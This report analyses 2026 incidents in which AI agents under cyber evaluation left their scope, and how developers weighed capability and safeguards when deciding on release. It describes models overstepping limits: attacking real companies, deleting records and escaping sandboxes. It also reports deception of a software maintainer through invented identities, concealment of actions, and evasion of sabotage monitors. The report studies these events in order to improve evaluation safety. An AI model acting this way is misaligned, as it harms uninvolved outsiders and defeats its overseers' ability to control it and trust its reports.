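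Evaluators run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agents' commands can affect. But a sandbox with an open internet connection protects only the evaluator's machines. AISI accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warned in August 2025 that more capable models are harder to evaluate safely.

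### The July test at AISI

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

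The most serious was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Mythos 5 tried to get such code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also contacted other people directly to try to persuade them to run its code. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

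The figure of 19 is a poor guide to how often models do this, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run. Counted by run, this happened in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35. The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and it also left accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

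AISI instructed the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, take over three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the range's networks as in scope and several systems as out of scope. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not explain what they could use it for. The instructions also contained no rule against deceiving people, which AISI had not thought necessary for models with alignment training. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the scope. The error can't be the whole explanation for agents going out of scope, because some did so even when they had the information they needed to solve the task as intended.

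On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the summer's incidents by calling for real-time oversight, because detection after the fact would not be enough (NCSC).

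AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access rather than granting it by default. It is also introducing extra checks that the intended route works, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls, but the cyber ranges, where agents were told to attack, did not.

### Offline tests that were online

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 also began in a cyber evaluation, but OpenAI ran that one itself. Its agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

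After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents in an environment built by Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the connection was open without either company knowing.

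Anthropic later found a fourth incident and investigated the first three in more depth.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
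| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet assessed in the same depth |

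The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and staff found them while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

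Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July. An OpenAI model was supposed to find hidden information in a simulated environment and had likewise been told it had no internet access. The fictional target's name matched a real domain, so the model broke into the real website and used credentials it found there. OpenAI stresses that the model needed neither a zero-day nor a sandbox escape, because the internet connection was open and the website appears to have had a basic weakness.

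A contractor that works for several developers can divide the cost of its equipment among them, but a single configuration error can also affect more than one of them. Irregular told OpenAI about related incidents in the same environment that involved other developers, whom OpenAI does not name. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that Meta has disclosed incidents involving its coding model, but this disclosure alone does not connect those incidents to Irregular.

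### Telling the failures apart

The immediate fault at Irregular was that the test environments were online when they were meant to be offline. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened otherwise, so closing the connection was the most urgent repair. Other repairs were also needed, because the models behaved badly once they were online.

Some of that behaviour may have come from ambiguous instructions. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, but its prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope. The model inferred that the company was in scope because its name matched and its systems were reachable from the exercise network. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of scope would probably have helped.

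AISI's instructions were ambiguous about internet use, which explains why the agents went online. But no sensible reading of them authorised Mythos 5 to deceive a stranger there. A human tester with permission to download tools would not have taken it as permission to invent colleagues and lobby a software maintainer.

Establishing that a model knowingly ignored a limit is harder, because it depends on what the model understood. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn that judgement and says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own account of them.

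Anthropic changed its view of the Mythos 5 incident after replaying it. Researchers restarted the model at chosen points in the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and that it interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

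In its July account, Anthropic cautiously suggested that newer models might respond better, because its internal research model had stopped without prompting. The replays also weakened that suggestion, since the same model continued the attack in most of them.

Mythos 5's prompt gave no scope and made a false statement about the internet, so these findings don't prove that the model defied a clear limit. They do show why an evaluator should keep investigating after finding the open connection. If the evaluator fixes only the network, the model will behave the same way the next time something is misconfigured.

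### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Internal tests of pre-release models resumed after a brief pause, while external ones remained on hold for several weeks. By 31 August it had restarted those too, as Reuters reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices to which it has asked every organisation testing its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit:

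- The test environment has no internet access by default. It connects only to the model's own interface, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Before the real runs, the tester has the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- The tester confirms that each task is solvable, because agents that cannot reach their target tend to look elsewhere.
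- Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions rather than facts. If testers write "You do not have internet access" and the network is misconfigured, the statement is false, and the model has a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection is open.

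Monitors can be misled in the same way as models. Anthropic checked its new monitors against the incidents and found that those that block actions during a run would have reliably caught them. But a monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor therefore needs evidence from the network itself and an independent description of where the range ends.

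OpenAI's commitments are less specific. On 4 August it promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on monitoring, credentials and stopping a run. Three days later, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, it said it would also give testing partners recommended security controls, but it did not list the controls or make them a condition of access. Irregular is preparing a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, which may give the industry a more detailed common standard.

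On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. The router error in Zero Energy, which AISI ran offline, shows that careful evaluators still make configuration mistakes. This time the mistake only made the result harder to interpret, because the agents had no connection to anyone else's systems.

The British government also plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the identification and reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Near misses matter here because a test connected to the internet by mistake would provide the same warning as a serious incident, without harming anyone, if no agent noticed the connection.

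### Measuring whether a model stays in scope

In its account of the safeguards Astra needed, OpenAI treats misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to severe harm, so evaluators have both to measure. A model that breaks a test's rules to inflate its score makes the measurement inaccurate, but one that leaves the range can harm outsiders even if its score is accurate.

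AISI studied this before Astra's release by simulating everything, including the internet and the people on it, and published the results on 28 September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. It describes an attack in which Astra created false identities, made harmless contributions to win trust, and deceived a simulated reviewer into approving malicious code.

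OpenAI's system card for Astra, published 25 days earlier, gives a much lower figure from AISI's simulations. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. The two figures must come from different sets of runs. The September study's percentages for Astra and Sol both fit 48 runs per model, with 14 and 3 completed attacks. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 14 in 48 and 60 in 499.

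The two figures also count different things, since the 12% refers to attacks on outside targets and the 29.2% to completed supply-chain attacks. Completed attacks would normally be less common than attempted ones, so the scenario in the September study probably pushed the model harder towards outside targets. The summary of failed attempts may have done this by suggesting that the permitted routes were exhausted. Neither figure estimates how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use.

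The September figures compare models under the same conditions, while the system card compares instructions. Astra's rate fell thirtyfold, to 2 in 500, when AISI excluded internet access more explicitly. Clearer wording is still not enough to rely on. If 0.4% were the true rate and runs were independent, an evaluation of 122 runs would have about a 39% chance of at least one such attack.

Those remaining cases come closest to a model ignoring a clear limit. In the September study, too, Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI reworded the instructions to limit the exercise to listed local systems. Astra's stated justification for some attacks was that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them.

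The study also found that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is an improvement, but the vague reply makes it hard to tell what Astra would do after a refusal. Evaluators could test this by changing the automated reply to a refusal.

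These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence includes replayed coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, and the planted system that Sol often attacked and Astra never did. Skill could explain part of the difference, since a more skilled model will complete more attacks even if it is no more willing to start them. But AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general. Astra most likely respects some boundaries better than Sol and others worse. Six days after publishing its system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

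Anthropic's replications of its own incidents produced a similar range of results. In a misconfigured CTF whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is unclear whether the 30% reflects recklessness or an accurate reading of the situation.

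AISI also names this difficulty as the main limitation of its study. A safe test of whether a model attacks real people has to use simulated people, and a model that notices the simulation may behave differently. Making the simulation more convincing helps, but the model's behavior in it will always be indirect evidence of how it would treat real people.

### What isolation costs

Cutting off the internet inevitably makes a test somewhat less realistic. An attacker who meets an unfamiliar program can look up flaws published last week, while a model in a sealed range can use only what it learned in training and what the evaluator has installed. Live monitoring can also lower scores. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, the monitor ends 12 for leaving the scope, and 44 of the other 88 succeed. The success rate is 44% if the stopped runs count as failures and 50% if they are left out. Neither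 figure is quite right, because the stopped runs may be those in which the model was most persistent. Evaluators should therefore report them separately.

Isolation mainly weakens evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model that fails in a sealed range might have succeeded with a search engine. A success in a sealed range is as convincing as one in an open range. Working offline, both Astra models took over Zero Energy in every completed run, and Irregular still found zero-days in tests without public internet access. Evaluators can partly make up for the missing internet access by putting local copies of tools, manuals and vulnerability databases inside the range.

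The best argument for open tests is that one of them revealed how Mythos 5 behaves. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI was set up to identify such new behaviour. AISI did discover something important, but the test exposed people who had not consented and who had to protect themselves. By early September, AISI had observed the same kind of conduct in a simulation that could not hurt anyone. But it designed that simulation knowing about the earlier incidents, and it acknowledges that finding failures nobody has seen before remains an open problem.

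Isolation should still be the default. If a model fails an offline test, the evaluator can state that the test was offline and draw a weaker conclusion. A more precise estimate doesn't help a stranger whose records an agent has deleted. Anthropic leaves room for exceptions when a test needs the internet, provided that it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This condition is sensible but hard to meet when the model can evade some monitors, and whoever wants the connection should bear the burden of proof.

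### Before the model arrives

A range operator's assurance that its environment is offline is no longer enough, because Irregular and Anthropic both mistakenly believed that theirs was. The operator needs to show a record of attempts to connect to the outside from every machine in the range, including those the agent is meant to capture. In Anthropic's incidents, the open connection was on machines that Claude accessed as part of the exercise. The record should date from immediately before the runs, since a later change to the network can invalidate it.

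The operator should also have a working solution within the scope for each task, and should check that no fictional company shares its name with a real domain. To show that its monitor works, the operator can stage a violation and report how long the monitor took to end the run. It should keep complete transcripts so that reviewers can search them again for anything they missed the first time.

Good security does not guarantee access, because developers and governments may refuse it for other reasons. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. By 12 October, AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements.

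Finally, the operator and the developer need to agree on whom to notify about an incident and how soon. AISI contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July, but OpenAI says AISI notified it on 3 August. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. People whose credentials an agent has stolen need to change them the same day, so the agreement should set a deadline in hours and require that victims be notified first.

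## What a release decision needs to know

After an evaluator has safely run a test, the result goes to people at the developer who did not run the test but must decide what to do with the model. They need to know how the test bears on their particular decision, which they can't learn from a success rate alone.

### Who decides, and on what documents

Under OpenAI's published procedure, staff compile the results of the automated evaluations into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as tests by human experts or an outside evaluator.

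When a model crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. The advisory group can then recommend release, request further tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes.

The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, and the advisory group has little power to resist it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group, which has no right to "filibuster". The board is the stronger check because it can reverse a decision, but only if its members understand the evidence well enough to disagree with the chief executive.

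Anthropic's main document is the Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve before it goes to the board. The report covers capabilities and safeguards together. Anthropic writes it on a schedule, so it may not coincide with a release.

Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2025, required a safety case for any model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before the model became generally available.

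### Capability and protection

There are two separate questions behind these documents, whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Evaluators have to measure capability with the safeguards off and the best tools they can give the model, but test the safeguards by leaving them on and trying to get past them. When a model takes over a range with its classifiers off, the result is therefore evidence only about whether it has reached the threshold.

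It is a mistake to run a capability test on the safeguarded model and treat a low score as proof of safety. OpenAI used to rely on this method but calls it "flawed" in the change log of its current framework. A low score shows that the safeguards stopped the evaluator's ordinary requests, but an attacker who is refused will try other ways of asking.

Even a good refusal rate is hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone with ten such prompts would still have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. The test measured only the refusals trained into the model, without the classifiers and monitors that surround the released version. Whether the protection is sufficient depends on how often all these safeguards fail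 together and how much an attacker can do with one success.

A better method combines the two measurements. When OpenAI's testers find a jailbreak, they first check how much forbidden help it unlocks, then run the jailbroken model on ExploitBench to see how much of its hacking skill remains. A jailbreak that gets past refusals but leaves the model bad at building exploits is less dangerous than one that preserves its full ability.

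Other companies' releases also affect the decision on safeguards. OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk that comparable models already create. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, as long as this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. An evaluation of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 could therefore influence which safeguards OpenAI requires for its own models, though it doesn't measure what those models can do.

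### What a test report should contain

The advisory group, the chief executive and the board rely on summaries, so those summaries have to give the conditions of a test next to its result.

| What to report | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and safeguard settings | Whether the result applies to the model up for release, and whether it is evidence of capability or of protection |
| Token budget, tools and number of attempts | Whether a failure is strong enough evidence to rule the capability out |
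| Successes out of attempts, with an interval | Whether the model has the capability, and how reliably |
| Furthest step reached and cause of failure | Whether to test again now with more resources, or wait for the next model |
| Human help: what kind, when and how much | Whether the model meets wording such as "without human intervention" |
| Defences present, including any people on watch | Whether the target counts as hardened |
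| Cost and time per success | Which attackers could afford the attack, and how long monitors would have to react |
| Results of earlier models under the same conditions | Whether the existing safeguards are still adequate |
| Actions outside the permitted scope | Whether staff can use the model internally, and with what containment |
| Clause of the threshold that the test addresses | Which safeguards the framework requires if the model succeeds |
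| Remaining doubt, including known faults in the test | Whether to act as a precaution, order more tests or delay the release |

Most of this fits into a few sentences, which a chief executive can act on more easily than a success rate alone. An evaluator might report that a named checkpoint, with its classifiers off and no human help, took over a patched but unmonitored network in 4 of 20 attempts (95% interval 8% to 42%). Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and most failures came at the same step, where the model could not crack a password. The result supports a finding of High if the network counts as reasonably hardened, but does not settle whether the model reaches Critical.

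Evaluators often don't report why a model failed, but the reason determines what the developer should do next. A model that ran out of tokens halfway through an attack might finish with twice as many, so the developer should repeat the test with more tokens before release. If the model had plenty of tokens left and kept trying the same wrong approach, more tokens would probably not help much.

How long an attack takes matters because safeguards need time to work. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its internal monitors detecting suspicious activity. In the most serious cases, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and if they can't, they should pause the work. That response could interrupt an exploit that takes 12 hours to build, but it would come too late if the model used a stolen password to delete a database in the first minute.

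The settings can also differ between two results in the same announcement. In its 1 September post on Astra, OpenAI notes that the published exploit scores are for a version available to approved security professionals. Readers who assumed the scores applied to the ordinary product would have overestimated what most customers could get it to do.

### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to designation

OpenAI had to answer both questions about Astra in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the previous night based on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert assessments. This assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

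OpenAI still took precautions because of the doubt. It paused non-compliant work, extended its monitoring, encrypted the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and restricted access to them. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Astra was only part of the reason. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had no role. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described the changes as a broader tightening of standards.

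On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. The most important new evidence came from laboratory tests in which OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack real, widely used software. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not share ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, and common tools for finding flaws.

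In the browser test, Astra found several unknown flaws and built a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the build they had given it lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. The final version escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

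In the operating-system test, Astra took less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a hardened system. An attacker would already need an account on the machine, so the exploit alone would not let an outsider in. According to OpenAI's post of 1 September, Astra combined several flaws, but according to the system card, the exploit used only one of several flaws Astra had found. Combining flaws is usually harder, so readers can't be sure how difficult a task Astra completed.

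The mistake with the browser build is instructive because it involved OpenAI's own experts and one of their most important tests. If they had stopped after 29 hours, OpenAI would have reported a success against a target less hardened than it believed. To correct the mistake, they had to step in once between the two parts of the test. They gave Astra a new target but no technical help, so this hardly weakens the claim that Astra worked on its own.

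### Which half of the threshold?

OpenAI needed to show only one of the two conditions for Critical, and most of its evidence concerns the one on zero-day exploits. The automated cyber tests in the system card cover finding flaws, building exploits and reverse engineering. OpenAI had retired its CTFs and CVE-Bench because models had become too good at them, and the card includes no result for Astra on OpenAI's own cyber range. The card's closest evidence on whole operations comes from Irregular's scenarios, whose targets are not fully hardened.

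The zero-day condition requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes two successes against hardened products in its expert-led tests, but doesn't name the products because doing so could help attackers before the makers issue patches. It also doesn't say how many products Astra attacked without success. Two successes in two attempts would be strong evidence that Astra can exploit many other systems, but two in twenty would suggest that it succeeds only against certain kinds of target.

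OpenAI's framework allows it to fill this gap with judgement, and mistakenly rating the model Critical would be safer than mistakenly rating it lower. The finding also worked against OpenAI's interests by delaying parts of Astra's development and limiting what customers could do with it, though a Critical rating may attract customers who want the most powerful model.

### No success on fully hardened targets

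Irregular's tests seem to contradict this finding. In them, Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI reported these results in the same system card in which it classed the model as Critical.

The two results are compatible, partly because the tests differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The products may also have differed, and neither organisation defines the boundary between "hardened" and "fully hardened". Astra escaped the sandbox in OpenAI's test, but in the one browser exploit that Irregular describes, the sandbox was switched off.

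A success is also stronger evidence than a failure here. If OpenAI's experts checked their exploit properly, Astra can break into at least one hardened browser, regardless of its results in Irregular's tests. Its failures in those tests are more useful for judging how widely it can do this. Astra left 140 of the 226 challenges unsolved, which is some reason to doubt that it can break into most products, but the threshold only requires that it can break into many.

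Repeating OpenAI's browser test outside the company would help settle the question. Irregular could run Astra against the same release with the same tools and time, and report only whether Astra succeeded. The result would be more informative than another benchmark score and would not reveal the product or the flaw.

### The case for the safeguards

Once OpenAI had accepted that Astra was Critical, the remaining question was whether its safeguards were good enough, both against misuse by attackers and against harmful actions by the model itself. For misuse, its worst scenarios were:

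- an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software
- the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure
- an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

Astra has several layers of protection against misuse. It is trained to refuse harmful requests, and a fast classifier flags conversations about cyber or biological topics. A second model then checks those conversations and can block an answer. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and can ban them.

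In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help build exploits, and it added countermeasures. Four private firms then looked for serious jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. The firms had an advantage over ordinary attackers because OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt. But OpenAI doesn't name the firms or say how long they tested, so readers can't judge how hard the firms tried.

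Restricting access provides much of the remaining protection. In OpenAI's tests, the default version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for verified defenders, Astra completed 92%. For simulated attacks that defenders use to test their own systems, the completion rate was 7.4% by default and 76.9% under Daybreak Blue. At launch, OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to expand Daybreak Blue later.

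The main safeguard for approved users is therefore OpenAI's judgement of who they are. A criminal who steals a defender's account gets much of what the classifiers block for everyone else. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it considered and requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on stronger account security. Even for these users, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of more advanced cyber tasks.

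### When capability weakens the safeguards

The second danger is harder to separate from capability, because a model that is good at breaking into systems may also break out of the ones that contain it. OpenAI tested this with Sandbox Bench, which has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally. Astra broke into 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Further barriers surround these components, so OpenAI's security doesn't depend on any one of them, but the result shows that the first barrier is weaker against Astra than against Sol.

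Monitoring also became less reliable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide sabotage from a monitor that read only its written reasoning, it was much better at it than Sol. A monitor built for the test, which could also see the model's actions, caught nearly all the sabotage. But Astra sometimes kept OpenAI's production monitor from giving an incident the highest priority, the level that immediately alerts the security team.

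For outside customers, the monitor runs while the model works, so some harm may happen before it pauses the model. The monitor can't automatically pause certain requests sent through OpenAI's API, because nothing links one request to the next.

OpenAI judged these weaknesses acceptable because the evasion appeared mostly when the company told Astra to hide, and because Astra broke fewer rules than Sol in its alignment tests. The first reason is reasonable for everyday use but less reassuring in a decision about severe harm, where one bad run may be enough. The system card also includes a warning from AISI, which tested how well overseers could monitor Astra but ran out of time to test monitoring on long tasks with tools. An escape would matter most during those tasks.

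The advisory group received the internal Safeguards Report, which contains details too sensitive to publish, and made its recommendation. The leadership found the safeguards sufficient, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its doubts.

### What outsiders knew before the release

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September include no results from a named outside evaluator. The system card, published on the day of the release, included findings from Irregular, AISI, Apollo Research and others. AISI published its study of unrequested supply-chain attacks 25 days later and its results on Zero Energy in December.

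OpenAI had at least some of these findings before it decided, so they could have influenced the decision. But nobody outside the company and its partners could examine them in time to object.

The delay in publication did little harm to the capability assessment, because OpenAI had already placed the model at its highest level and an outside test could hardly have led to a stricter classification. The delay mattered more for the safeguards, where OpenAI was making a reassuring claim. If the jailbreak tests or AISI's warning had been published earlier, other researchers could have pointed out gaps while OpenAI could still postpone the launch. For Critical models, OpenAI could adopt a rule of publishing a summary of outside safeguard tests a week before release, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

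The rules are also open to criticism. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It announced a revision in August 2026, but two weeks later it classified Astra under the existing thresholds. OpenAI responds that it held the model to stricter controls than before and delayed parts of the work until those controls were in place. The controls were substantial, but OpenAI was designing them while it prepared the release they were supposed to govern, which a framework written in advance should prevent.

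### Precaution without proof

OpenAI's precautionary decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, in February 2026, rested on much weaker evidence.

"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for safeguards when the possible harm is large and the safeguards cost fairly little. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss from releasing such a model without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, a developer should apply them whenever pL is greater than C. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but if L is a hundred times C, any probability above 1% is enough.

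The safeguards also hinder some defensive work. A model that refuses to write a proof of concept for an attacker also refuses a security team that needs one to convince a software maker. If a developer treats every new model as High, users can no longer tell from the label which models are unusually dangerous. By September, OpenAI was also treating GPT-6 Luna, its fastest and cheapest new model, as High.

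According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI's coming Codex updates would reach High. He planned to start with restrictions against cybercrime and later do more to help people fix flaws. He argued that OpenAI should still release the models because even more powerful ones were coming, so software makers needed to start using current models to find and fix weaknesses quickly.

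A more serious problem is that a precautionary label leaves unclear which duties come with it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a High cyber model on a large scale internally. But it describes the danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. This could mean that every High cyber model used this way needs the safeguards, but OpenAI can also argue that a model without such autonomy does not. A company that adopts a label as a precaution should state which of the label's requirements it will meet. Otherwise, it can claim credit for caution while choosing the easier requirements.

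### Withholding without a threshold

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. The main reason it gave was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. Anthropic let a limited group of organisations use the model for defensive work.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company made this decision at its own discretion and did more than its written thresholds required.

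Outside tests probably played a supporting part in the release decision. The model took over a weakly defended network on AISI's range, which is a reason to worry about small firms. Anthropic was also concerned about flaws in software that almost everyone uses, and its own search for unknown flaws in current products gave more direct evidence of that danger.

The main objection is that Anthropic, a private company, decided who could protect themselves first. A hospital or software project outside the chosen group was exposed to the same flaws but couldn't use the model to find them. Because Anthropic applied no published threshold, outsiders had no fixed standard for judging when it should widen access.

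The argument for Anthropic's approach is that defenders need a head start on attackers, which they would not have had if everyone had been given access. That head start lasted three months. In July, AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, could also attack small, weakly defended networks. Three months is enough time to find many flaws, since the British government's trial produced 407 findings in one month. But it is often too little time to install the fixes on every affected machine, particularly in organisations that can't take their systems offline.

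OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities, whereas Anthropic restricted access to its whole model. OpenAI's method lets many more people use the model for ordinary work, but it fails if someone finds a reliable jailbreak. Anthropic's method doesn't depend on classifiers blocking misuse by millions of users, though it still depends on the chosen organisations keeping their access secure. Restricting the whole model makes more sense when the developer has had little time to test its safeguards, and restricting only its cyber abilities makes more sense once independent testers have seriously tried to break those safeguards.

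### Decisions after Astra

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, treated both as High, and gave them the same safeguards as their predecessors. A week later, it added an appendix to Astra's system card covering dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. Such an agent has more opportunities to do harm than one that answers a single request. Under OpenAI's framework, a significant change in how people can use a model may require a new assessment even if the model stays the same.

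The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra did not go ahead. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anyone deciding whether to release the model based only on its capabilities would have missed this problem.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised model that it rated Critical, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* page. With Astra, OpenAI had tried to keep most users away from the strongest cyber skills. GPT-6 Cyber is meant to provide them, so its safety depends even more on who gets access and whether they can keep their accounts secure. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

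In December, three months after Astra's release, AISI's results on Zero Energy added evidence about whole attacks on hardened networks, the half of the Critical threshold that OpenAI had tested least. The results did not change Astra's classification, since OpenAI had already rated the model Critical. They could still justify reviewing its safeguards, because OpenAI's case for release assumed that the safeguards could stop a whole attack as well as the creation of a single exploit.
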